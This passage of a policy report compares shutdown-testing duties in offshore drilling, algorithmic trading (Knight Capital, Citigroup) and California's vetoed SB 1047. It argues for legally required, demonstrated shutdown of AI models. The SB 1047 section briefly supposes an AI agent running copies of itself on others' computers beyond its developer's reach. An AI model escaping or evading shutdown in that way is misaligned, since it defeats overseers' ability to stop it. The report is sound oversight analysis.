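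The operator submits shearing tests and calculations for all the pipe it will use in the well, corrected for the highest expected pressure. After the cut, the ram must hold its full rated pressure for five minutes before anyone reopens it. This pressure test would have exposed the problem with the 6⅝-inch pipe. No routine test combines the deadman, the cut, full pressure and a flowing well, so the evidence that the system would work in a real emergency still depends on engineers' judgement about how these parts interact.

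Operators may add an acoustic control system, which sends commands to the seafloor as sound. If they do, they must demonstrate to the district manager that it "will function in the proposed environment and conditions", according to the eCFR. A law on AI could borrow this wording, because it requires the operator to justify the test conditions as well as the result.

Under *What are the general requirements for BOP systems and system components?* in the eCFR, an operator whose modification requires new circuit drawings must suspend work until the district manager approves the drawings. After an equipment failure, the operator must notify BSEE and the manufacturer within 30 days of identifying it and start an investigation within 90 days of the failure. Since manufacturers supply many rigs, a fault found on one rig can lead to repairs on others.

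### Ten years of revisions

BSEE brought most of these requirements together in *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016), a rule that provided for BSEE to approve the organisations that verified the equipment.

BSEE's 2019 revision replaced that approval scheme with independent third parties. It also let operators apply to run pressure tests every 21 days. The Department of the Interior, BSEE's parent department, said in *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) that the revision removed "unnecessary regulatory burdens" while maintaining safety. Environmental groups sued, arguing that BSEE had disregarded the evidence behind the original rule. Harvard EELP's timeline, *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, also mentions reports that BSEE had already granted 1,700 waivers. The strength of a test duty therefore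 depends partly on how many exemptions the regulator has given.

By 2023, under another president, BSEE said that the 2019 rule had "weakened certain safety provisions". BSEE's new rule required blowout preventers to be able to seal the well at the highest expected pressure at all times. *New Final Well Control Rule takes effect in October*, in the trade magazine Offshore, lists other changes. Operators had to submit the third party's qualifications with their permit applications and send failure data to BSEE even if a designated third party also collected it. If BSEE could not attend a test, operators had to send it the results within 72 hours.

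In February 2026 BSEE proposed to reverse part of this. Operators would have 120 days to start a failure investigation and would show the third party's qualifications only on request (Federal Register, 2026). If there was a designated third party, failure reports would go only to it. BSEE estimated the savings at about $434,000 over ten years, very little for an industry of this size. The proposal would not change the test schedule, but BSEE would receive less information unless it asked.

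In July 2026 the Interior Department merged BSEE with the bureau that leases offshore areas. The existing rules stay in force, according to Mondaq's *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration*. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Democrats and environmentalists think the merger undoes important reforms made after the accident.

### Does testing wear out the equipment?

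The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, argues in a fact sheet on the well control rule that frequent pressure tests fatigue the rubber parts and make the whole system less reliable. It favours pressure tests every 21 days, which it says have proved reliable worldwide, and would keep the weekly function tests.

The argument is plausible, since each test loads the seals that must hold in an emergency. But by the simple formula in the last section, changing the interval from 14 to 21 days raises the average probability of failure by half if the failure rate stays the same. To offset that, running about 17 tests a year instead of 26 would have to reduce the failure rate by a third. To settle the matter, research would have to show that tests cause enough wear to make that much difference, not just that they cause some.

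As a compromise, BSEE allows the 21-day interval in exchange for other evidence. The operator must monitor the equipment's sensors continuously, analyse how one failure could lead to others, track recurring faults and report the data every quarter. The district manager can also order more frequent tests if the equipment performs badly.

The wear argument also applies to only some of the tests. Checking a battery under load or the direction a coil pulls doesn't strain the rubber seals, and such checks could have found the faults in both pods. An operator can run these checks often and leave more time between tests that load the seals. An AI company that objects to frequent shutdown tests because they disrupt its service could likewise test detection and command often and stop the live service less often.

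## Testing the decision to stop: trading firms and Knight Capital

Software can automatically test an alarm or a stop command every night. The decision to stop after an alarm is harder to test, because it is often made by a person who may miss the alarm, hesitate or want to find the cause first. The stock market offers a well-documented example. Trading software can lose millions of dollars a minute while its owners are still working out what is wrong.

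### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, an error in its trading software cost the company more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, describes the events in its order against Knight, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

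Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router's code without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the customer's order was complete.

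In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. The router ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

On August 1, events unfolded as follows:

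1. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.
2. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received.
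3. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. No automatic control enforced the limit. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these came from.
4. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Power Peg then started on those servers too.
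5. Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes.

The router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

Knight went back to the previous version of its software, which is usually a sensible response to a bad update. This spread the fault, because orders still arrived with the reused flag, which made the old code run Power Peg. A rollback is a repair, and it works only if the staff have understood the problem. An AI developer takes the same risk if it responds to dangerous behaviour by restoring last month's model without first stopping the service.

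### Where the shutdown path failed

| Link | What went wrong at Knight |
|---|---|
| Detection | Staff did not read the emails. The position monitor raised no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |
| Decision | Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and looked for the cause first |
| Command | Exceeding a position limit did not send the router a command to stop |
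| Execution | The attempted fix started Power Peg on seven more servers |
| Confirmation | No control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it |

Detection was poor, but senior staff did see the positions when the market opened. The costliest failure was probably in deciding when to stop the router. The SEC concluded that Knight should have told its technology staff clearly when to take a faulty system off the market, but it did not find that they were unable to do so. If an inspector had told them the day before to take the router off the market, they might well have done so within minutes, and Knight would have passed a shutdown test.

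A rough calculation shows why Knight should have halted trading before looking for the cause. Suppose that an unnecessary halt would have cost Knight $1 million (an invented figure) and that staff expected to need 15 minutes to find the fault. If the fault was real, trading through those 15 minutes would cost about $150 million. Halting first is then better if the chance of a real fault is above about 0.7%. Staff may still hesitate, perhaps because the cost of an unnecessary halt is certain and everyone knows who ordered it.

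A firm can do this calculation in advance and base a written rule on it, for example that staff must disconnect any system whose positions they cannot explain within two minutes. The rule also protects anyone who follows it and turns out to be wrong.

Some limits can be passed too quickly for a person to intervene. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $150 million a minute, fast enough to pass a $2 million limit in less than a second. Only an automatic stop can enforce such a limit. By the time of the SEC's order, Knight had an automatic stop for certain strategies of one trading group. People still decide when an automatic stop should act, but they do so in advance by setting the threshold.

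### The rule that Knight broke

In November 2010, the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The last parts took effect eight months before Knight's failure, although some accounts treat the rule as a response to it. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

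A broker with direct access to the market must:

- have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits
- have similar controls against erroneous orders, including duplicates
- keep a written description of its controls
- review at least once a year whether they are effective
- have its chief executive certify every year that they comply with the rule.

The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2011), does not mention a kill switch. The limits it requires should stop bad orders automatically, but it does not require a broker to have a separate emergency stop or to decide who may use one. The SEC found Knight in breach partly because its main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades had happened and could not block anything.

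The words "reasonably designed" let one rule cover thousands of different systems. But a firm can learn little from them about what would satisfy the rule, and it may find out only when the SEC investigates a failure.

In its first assessment of its controls, Knight listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Later, staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate the controls or just to confirm that they existed. A review should start from a list of things that could go wrong, because one that starts from a list of existing controls is unlikely to find a missing one.

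A test had already caused Knight a loss in October 2011, ten months before it lost sixty times as much. Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise, and one trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost almost $7.5 million. It then added a check of the test data to a list and changed how that one system worked. According to the SEC, it did not ask more broadly whether it could block erroneous orders from any source.

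### What changed in the United States

As part of the settlement, Knight had to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed code, enforced its limits and responded to incidents. The consultant would report to both the SEC and Knight. This requirement is close to a duty to demonstrate emergency shutdown, but it applied to only one company, after the harm had occurred.

Nasdaq and other exchanges began to offer their members optional kill switches. The member sets a limit on its exposure, and the exchange stops accepting its orders if its exposure exceeds that limit. The switch works even when the member's software is out of control and its staff are confused. But each exchange sees only its own share of the firm's trading, so a firm could stay within its limit on every exchange and still be in serious trouble overall.

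The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises US brokers, issued Regulatory Notice 15-09 in 2015. The notice recommends practices for developing, testing and supervising trading algorithms, but it is guidance and creates no new legal duty.

Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, requires exchanges, clearing agencies and some other trading venues to test their disaster recovery plans at least once a year. It does not cover ordinary brokers such as Knight. These organisations must run the tests with selected members and coordinate the tests across the industry. The tests are meant to show that the market can keep running after a disaster, for example from a backup site. They do not have to include practising how to stop a member's runaway software.

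The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, proposed to go further in 2015. Its Regulation AT would have required trading firms to be able to switch off their algorithms and cancel their orders immediately. The industry objected most strongly to a provision that would have given the government access to firms' source code. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted general principles for exchanges instead. A drafter might conclude that a shutdown duty should have its own bill, so that objections to other provisions are less likely to defeat it.

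### The European kill function

The European Union requires a kill function by name. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to "cancel immediately" any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, which lets it stop one algorithm without stopping everything. Knight's staff could have used the same information to find the fault. The United Kingdom kept the regulation when it left the EU.

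Article 12 alone would have done little for Knight because cancelling unexecuted orders does not undo completed trades or stop a router from sending new orders, and Knight's orders were executing within moments. Article 14 addresses this by requiring arrangements to shut down the algorithm or the whole system, without disrupting the market, and to manage the remaining positions. A trading firm's safe state has to account for those positions. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held more than $6 billion in positions.

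Article 15 also requires an automatic stop. After a preset number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated staff member switches it on again. A machine's emergency stop likewise requires a person to restart the machine deliberately. With a sensible threshold, this control would probably have stopped Power Peg early.

Under Article 9, the firm must assess itself every year. Its risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors (if it has any) check the report, and its senior management approves it. The firm must correct any deficiencies, but the article sets no deadline and does not require an outsider to watch a test.

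None of these American or European rules expressly requires a firm to use its kill function in a test, though two of the EU articles come close to requiring this.

| Provision | Test or review required | Does it cover the stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 15c3-5 (US) | Annual review of the controls | Only if the firm treats a stop as one of its controls |
| Regulation SCI (US) | Annual disaster recovery test | No, it tests whether the market can keep running |
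| Article 10 (EU) | Annual stress test of trading systems and the controls in Articles 12 to 18 | Yes, but it does not expressly require the firm to use it |
| Article 12 (EU) | None of its own | It requires only the ability to cancel orders |
| Article 14 (EU) | Annual test of continuity arrangements | It covers the policy for using the kill function and the arrangements for shutdown |
| Article 16 (EU) | Periodic test of emergency contacts | It covers whether people with enough authority can reach each other in time |

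The Article 10 stress test must run at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months, without affecting live trading. The article can fairly be read as requiring the kill function to work under this load, but a firm could argue that it only has to show that the function's software keeps running. A drafter could prevent this argument by requiring the firm to cancel all orders during the test and record how long this took.

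Twice the normal peak may also be too low. A runaway algorithm can produce far more orders than the firm sends on a busy day, and the test becomes easier after six quiet months. A better test load would be the most orders the firm's systems could physically send.

### Citigroup: 284 alerts and no decision

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company wanted to sell shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for the dollar value, creating an order worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes what happened to the order minute by minute.

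A window showed 711 warnings, and the trader could see 18 of them without scrolling. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings". Fixed limits blocked $248 billion of the order. The next window showed a total of $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". A limit on the total value would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but the London desk did not have one.

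Within six seconds of reaching the execution system, the order generated 284 alerts about its size. The team that normally watched these alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass them on. Staff at that desk were calling colleagues and checking the news to find out why European markets were falling, and did not connect the fall with their own company.

The trader looked at another screen at 9:07, noticed the mistake, and cancelled the order at 9:10:30 after several attempts. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, on which it lost $48 million. Another monitoring team reported the problem by email at 9:31.

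The order traded for just under 14 minutes. Nobody realised that anything was wrong with it for about three quarters of that time, and the rest was spent finding and cancelling it. The EU regulation, in the version the UK kept, requires monitoring systems to raise alerts within five seconds, but Citigroup's case shows that alerts achieve little if nobody acts on them. Faster alerts would not have helped. After an earlier incident, a trader said that data problems often triggered the warning window, so traders had probably learned to dismiss it, and fewer alerts might have helped.

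The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, describes four years of problems with Citigroup's controls. Citigroup had tested each system separately but had never followed an order through all of them. US reactor owners may also test in parts, but the parts have to overlap.

One of Citigroup's failures, in 2021, exactly fits the definition of a hidden failure. In January, staff asked for some redundant checks to be switched off, and a software bug also disabled the control against duplicate orders. Nobody noticed for four months. In May, the system began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock. Citigroup's monitoring staff saw no alerts, because the disabled control would have raised them. The exchange spotted the problem at 2:27 p.m. Citigroup's technicians asked a trading desk for approval, then stopped the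 orders by 2:45. The system sent a million orders in all, and at that rate about 60% of them came after the exchange had noticed.

Thresholds can also change without proper review. During the market turmoil of March 2020, Citigroup raised the price movement that would suspend trading in a stock from 5% to 15%, and it did not review the change until after the 2022 error. In another system, traders changed a limit on order size about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval. A test of an automatic stop should therefore check what the current threshold is, who can change it, and whether the stop works when a price or position crosses it.

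The FCA and the PRA together fined Citigroup about £61.6 million. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. Citigroup's auditors had warned in 2018 that it might be unable to monitor kill switch activations properly. In 2021 they found that its testing teams could not show they had done adequate annual tests. The PRA had also criticised Citigroup's controls year after year. Citigroup had fixed many of the problems, but no deadline forced it to stop trading until it had fixed the rest, as a reactor's licence would have.

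### Rehearsing the decision

A firm can test the decision to stop without interrupting trading. An examiner needs only a copy of the monitoring screen, some invented data, and a test system to receive the stop command. Without warning the staff on duty, the examiner would rehearse the Knight failure by making the screen show an unexplained position growing by $150 million a minute. The examiner would then record when somebody noticed, when a person with authority ordered a stop, and whether anyone tried to repair the system first.

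Citigroup's error happened on a public holiday, when one team was covering for another. An examiner could easily add difficult conditions by holding a drill on such a day or making the responsible manager unreachable. Some drills should include something unusual but harmless that does not justify a stop. Otherwise, staff could pass every drill by stopping whenever anything looks unusual, which would be costly in real trading.

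During these drills, staff must not trade on the invented data, as Knight's desk did in 2011, and a real alarm must end the drill at once. A dozen successful drills would be too few to prove much statistically, and they would involve different people on different days. They are mainly useful for finding faults, such as an alert that nobody reads or a manager who believes that someone else has the authority to stop.

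### What supervisors have found since

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, requested more data and met some firms. It found that the assessments had improved since its last review in 2018 and that all ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market.

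The weaknesses were mostly in the evidence. Some firms had left parts of the regulation out of their self-assessments. Some had tested their algorithms in too few market scenarios, and others had no clear record of who was responsible for each control. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders.

The published review does not mention kill functions, so it does not show whether any of the ten firms had ever tried theirs. A regulator that reads self-assessments will mostly learn about what the law required firms to assess. If the regulation had expressly required a kill test, the FCA could have compared ten sets of results.

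The FCA followed up with attestations, in which a senior person formally confirms that the firm has done or will do something. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, the FCA said it had used attestations with two firms and had made no further data requests since the review.

### What a chief executive's signature shows

An attestation resembles the annual certification in Rule 15c3-5. The case for making executives sign is that, at almost no cost to the regulator, it gives the person who controls the budget a reason to ask whether the controls work. It also prompts questions at lower levels of the firm. Before Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012, eight senior employees had signed their own statements. Certification can also lead to tests. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of guidance for brokers, describes periodic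 testing of the controls as the basis for the certification.

A signature, however, is weak evidence that a stop works. Knight's certificate stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The chief executive did not notice this drafting mistake and thought he was certifying compliance. The statements from the eight employees contained a similar mistake, and they too believed that Knight complied.

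The SEC treated the wording as a violation, but correct wording would have been no better as evidence, because nine people would have sincerely certified that the controls complied when they did not. All nine relied on the same reviews, which had not considered a malfunction of the router, so one mistake could mislead them all.

The threat of punishment discourages lying and carelessness, but it does not help an executive who is honestly mistaken. It might also make some executives prefer vague wording or avoid asking questions whose answers they would have to disclose. At Knight, the threat was probably small compared with the danger of a trading failure. The SEC's order imposed the $12 million penalty on the company, not on its chief executive, and the failure had already cost almost forty times as much.

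The PRA takes a more practical approach in its statement *SS5/18*. It expects firms that trade by algorithm to assign ownership of their kill-switch controls and name the senior managers responsible for algorithmic trading. These steps do not prove that the switch works, but they should settle before an emergency who is responsible for it, and Knight's staff needed that clarity more than a certificate.

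Certification would be more useful if executives had to sign statements of specific fact instead of a conclusion. A statement such as "Our controls comply" can be wrong without the executive finding out. If an executive certifies, for example, that staff disconnected the router on March 3, 40 seconds after the first alert, and that two faults remain open, both the executive and a regulator who asks for the records can check those facts. The same would be true of a certificate signed by the head of an AI company.

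## The full-shutdown duty in California's vetoed SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required large AI developers to be able to shut their models down. Both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, but the governor vetoed it a month later, so nobody knows how the courts would have read it. Its shutdown clause is still useful to study because the bill combined it with a written plan, an annual compliance statement signed by a senior officer, and an outside audit, but did not require a shutdown test.

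### What had to stop

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that gave a covered model a large amount of further training, costing over $10 million, created a new covered model. Under the bill, a company that did either kind of training was a "developer".

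Before starting to train a covered model, the developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined a full shutdown as the end of operation of all of the following:

- the training of a covered model
- a covered model controlled by a developer
- all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer.

The first item, on training, was not limited to what the developer controls, but this probably made no difference, since a developer normally controls its own training. The limit determined what the other two items covered, yet the bill did not define "controlled". The word clearly included a copy on the developer's own servers and clearly excluded one that a stranger had downloaded. It is less clear whether a developer controls a copy that a cloud company runs for it under a contract, or one on a customer's servers that the developer may switch off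 only if the customer breaks the licence.

The definition would also have excluded a stolen copy, or one that an AI agent had started on someone else's computer. The developer could have met the legal definition of a full shutdown while the most dangerous copy kept running. The limit is reasonable, because no developer can promise to stop a copy it cannot reach, but a clause with this limit should also require the developer to report any copies it has lost.

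Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The definition also seems to contain a drafting mistake, because it counted a copy with a little further training as a derivative only if that training cost more than $10 million. If a developer had spent $1 million adapting its model for hospitals, the result would have been neither a new covered model nor clearly a derivative. A court might well have treated it as the original model, or as a copy combined with other software. But adapted versions are common, so a shutdown duty should make clear whether it covers them.

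The definition required operation to cease but included little else about the safe state. The bill did not specify how long the shutdown had to last, who could restart the model, or what should happen to instructions that an AI agent had already sent to other systems.

### "Promptly", and the risk to critical infrastructure

The duty began before training because a model might become dangerous before its developer releases it. But there is no model to stop before training, so a developer could at most have shown that it could halt a trial run on the same computers. That would have been little evidence that it could shut down the service customers used a year later.

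The bill set no time limit beyond the word "promptly" and did not specify when the time started. A developer could have counted from its decision to stop, leaving out any delay in detecting the danger or making that decision. Counting this way, Knight Capital might have described its 45-minute stop as prompt.

The bill also required a developer enacting a full shutdown to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. This concern is sensible because a power company might depend on the model.

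The clause would have made the developer weigh the consequences of a shutdown in the middle of the emergency, which ISO 13850 is meant to avoid for machines. It would have been better to require that assessment in advance. The clause's mention of shutting down "particular" derivatives suggests that its drafters had narrower stops in mind, but the bill required only the ability to stop everything.

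### A second switch at the data centre

The bill gave a parallel duty to anyone operating a large computing cluster, which it defined partly by a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster could train a covered model in about twelve days running continuously at its theoretical maximum. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to have written policies for checking the customer's identity and purpose. The operator also had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

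This could have been a valuable backup, because a cluster operator can cut off the computers even if the developer's own shutdown fails or its managers refuse to act. A boron injection system can similarly stop a reactor whose control rods are stuck. The backup is weaker when the developer owns the cluster, because the same staff may be responsible for both shutdowns. A customer may also run copies of a model on several companies' clusters, and the bill did not require the operators to coordinate.

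The bill required even less evidence from the operator than from the developer. The operator had to keep records of its actions and policies for seven years and show them to the state's Attorney General on request. It did not have to submit an annual statement, hire an auditor or say when it would use its switch. The wording was also loose, because the bill defined "full shutdown" in terms of a developer's models but applied it here to a customer's computing resources, which could be running many models of any size.

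### Did anyone have to try the shutdown?

The final text did not require a developer or cluster operator ever to test the shutdown, so in this report's terms the shutdown duty was a capability duty. The bill's explicit testing duties were about whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer had to record those tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, but did not have to keep any such record for the shutdown.

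The bill would still have produced some evidence about the shutdown, first through the safety and security protocol, a written plan that the developer had to complete before training. The plan had to describe in detail how the developer would meet its obligations, including the shutdown duty, and the conditions for shutting the model down. The developer had to publish the plan and send it to the Attorney General, with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and confidential information. The Attorney General could request the full version.

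The developer would also have had to make sure that staff implemented the protocol "as written". If a developer wrote that it would shut the model down after a certain kind of incident, or test the shutdown every quarter, it would have been legally required to do so. But the developer chose what to promise, and a cautious lawyer would have advised promising little. The bill gave developers one incentive to promise more, because a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care to prevent harm could consider whether its protocol was worse than those of comparable companies. If one large developer had promised quarterly tests, the others might have felt some pressure to do the same.

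Each year, the developer would have had to re-evaluate the "capabilities" and safeguards it had put in place. The text could be read as requiring the developer to try the shutdown, or as allowing its engineers to reread the design and conclude that nothing needed to change.

The bill then required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance for the Attorney General. This was better than the certificate Knight's chief executive signed, because the officer had to describe how they had verified compliance, which documents they had reviewed and what "testing or other evaluation" supported the statement. An officer could still have relied on a memo instead of a shutdown test, but the Attorney General would have known. The first statement was due within 30 days after the developer began using the model for something other than training and evaluation.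 If training and evaluation took nine months, the shutdown duty could have applied for ten months before anyone had to sign a statement.

A shutdown failure in a real emergency would probably have come to light through incident reports. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, including a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. A shutdown that failed while a model was doing damage would fit this description, but it's doubtful that one that failed when the model was doing no damage would. The bill also protected employees who told the Attorney General that their company was breaking the rules, and an engineer who knew that the stop command did not work might have been the best source of evidence.

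### What an auditor could have concluded

From January 2026, every developer of a covered model would have had to hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance, including with the shutdown duty. The auditor's report would have had to assess the developer's steps to comply and its internal controls, and list any violations. The developer would then have had to publish a redacted version and send it to the Attorney General.

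The bill gave the auditor a right to see unredacted materials but did not mention a right to watch or order a test. The table shows what the auditor could have stated from the evidence the bill guaranteed.

| Statement | Could the auditor have made it? |
|---|---|
| The developer has a written shutdown plan and has named senior staff responsible for compliance | Yes |
| The developer has kept the promises in its plan, including any promise to run tests | Yes, from its records |
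| The developer cannot stop some of the copies it controls | Yes, if the documents revealed the gap |
| The shutdown works | Only if the developer had chosen to test it or had needed to use it |
| The shutdown is prompt | Only as an opinion, because the bill set no limit |
| The developer broke the law by never testing its shutdown | No, unless its own plan had promised tests |

A strict auditor might have objected to the last row, because a developer that has never tried its shutdown can hardly prove that it has the capability the bill required. The auditor could fairly have made this criticism in the report. But the developer could have answered that the bill did not require a test, and then hired a less demanding auditor the following year. The bill also did not require anyone to accept the report before the developer could continue operating.

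State officials could perhaps have closed this gap without a new law. The bill required California's Government Operations Agency to issue binding audit rules by January 2027, a year after the first audits were due. Those rules might have required auditors to witness a shutdown test. (The bill's cross-reference to them mistakenly pointed to a subdivision about computing thresholds.) The agency also had to publish guidance on developers' duties, which developers only had to "consider".

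An earlier version of the bill would have given the audit more force. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, proposed that from 2028 developers obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The final bill started the audits two years earlier but dropped the certificate. If the committee's version had also specified a shutdown test, it would have been close to a duty to demonstrate shutdown.

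### How the clause changed for open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers. The first versions of SB 1047 seemed to require developers to switch off those copies, which they have no practical way of doing.

The legislature amended the bill at least ten times between March and August 2024, according to the dates on the bill's June text and in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). The table gives the definition of "full shutdown" in four versions.

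| Version | What had to stop | Copies that other people had downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| April 16 | The model and all copies and derivatives on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | Covered, on a literal reading |
| June 5 | The same, but only on computers of the original developer or a cluster operator | Excluded if the licence was open to anyone without negotiation |
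| Committee proposal, June 18 | "Any of" training, a covered model, and derivatives that the developer controls | Excluded if the developer does not control them |
| Final text | "All of" training, and the models and derivatives that the developer controls | Excluded |

Supporters of open models worried that only closed models could meet the original duty, according to *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, from MultiState's newsletter on state AI laws. They had a strong case, because the California Legislature's April text defined "person" to include practically any individual or private organisation. The developer might therefore have needed a way to stop a model on a stranger's laptop. In that case, it would have had to build a remote switch into the model, which users could probably have removed, or not publish the weights.

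The June 5 amendment tried to solve this with an exception for models under a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor negotiated separately by the parties. The wording takes some effort to follow, but it describes a typical open licence, whose terms anyone may accept.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, called the exception hard to interpret and insufficient. In a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the Chamber said that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models, and that the law might hold them liable for uses they could not control, which would discourage them from publishing weights. In its view, liability belonged with the user who meant to do harm.

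The committee accepted the first complaint. It rewrote the definition so that developers could build the shutdown into the hardware that trains or runs a model, instead of into the model itself. In its analysis, the committee assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The change probably also made shutdown more reliable, because cutting off the computers does not depend on how the model behaves. However, the committee's words "any of" weakened the requirement, since a company that could halt only its training runs might have claimed to comply. The final text corrected this by using "all of".

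Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned document written in the bill's defence, says that under the final wording the shutdown duty did not extend to copies run by other people, because the developer does not control them. It adds that the bill let each developer choose its own shutdown method.

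This answers the objection about shutdown but not the one about liability. Other parts of the final bill still required developers to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm, with no exception for copies outside their control. Supporters replied that negligence law already requires reasonable care, and that the bill excluded harms that the developer's release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. The two sides therefore disagreed about who should pay when a stranger misuses a published model, which a definition of shutdown could not settle.

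The narrower definition also had a drawback, because the more copies a developer gave away, the smaller the share of them that its shutdown had to reach. A developer's last effective control over a published model is the decision to publish it. SB 1047 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it did not require the developer to assume, when judging that risk, that no shutdown would be available after release. A future law could add that requirement in one sentence.

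Other amendments removed wording that would have produced better evidence about the shutdown. The April version required periodic re-evaluation to ensure that the model and its users "cannot remove or bypass" the developer's capabilities and safeguards. To show this, a developer would almost have had to let someone try to remove or bypass them. The final text kept the re-evaluation but dropped this purpose. Earlier versions also put the annual certification under penalty of perjury, but the final bill did not. The amendments also removed courts' express power to order the shutdown or deletion of models that developers controlled, which the law firm Orrick (2024) reported was still in the bill in July. The final text mentioned only injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", though a judge could probably have ordered a shutdown on that basis.

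### The veto did not mention shutdown

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly that it selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. Smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

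Although Newsom vetoed the bill, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences, and thought that California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

Newsom's veto message does not mention shutdown, although the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) listed the duty among the bill's main requirements. Newsom may have had no objection to the duty, or may have seen no need to discuss details of a bill he was rejecting for its scope. Either way, the veto is not evidence that a shutdown duty is unworkable.

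His objection about size does apply to such a duty. A small model that controls industrial equipment may need a reliable stop more than a large one that mostly drafts emails. A legislature could meet this objection by basing who must have a shutdown on what the system can do and where it operates, without rewording the duty itself.

### The clause as a test duty

Five additions can turn the original clause into a duty to test shutdown. In this version, text in ordinary type comes from SB 1047 and text in bold is new. Bracketed labels name the additions, and the numbers are only examples.

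> Before beginning to initially train a covered model, the developer shall implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown **of every copy that it runs or that others run for it by agreement [scope], within fifteen minutes of the first alarm [time limit].**
>
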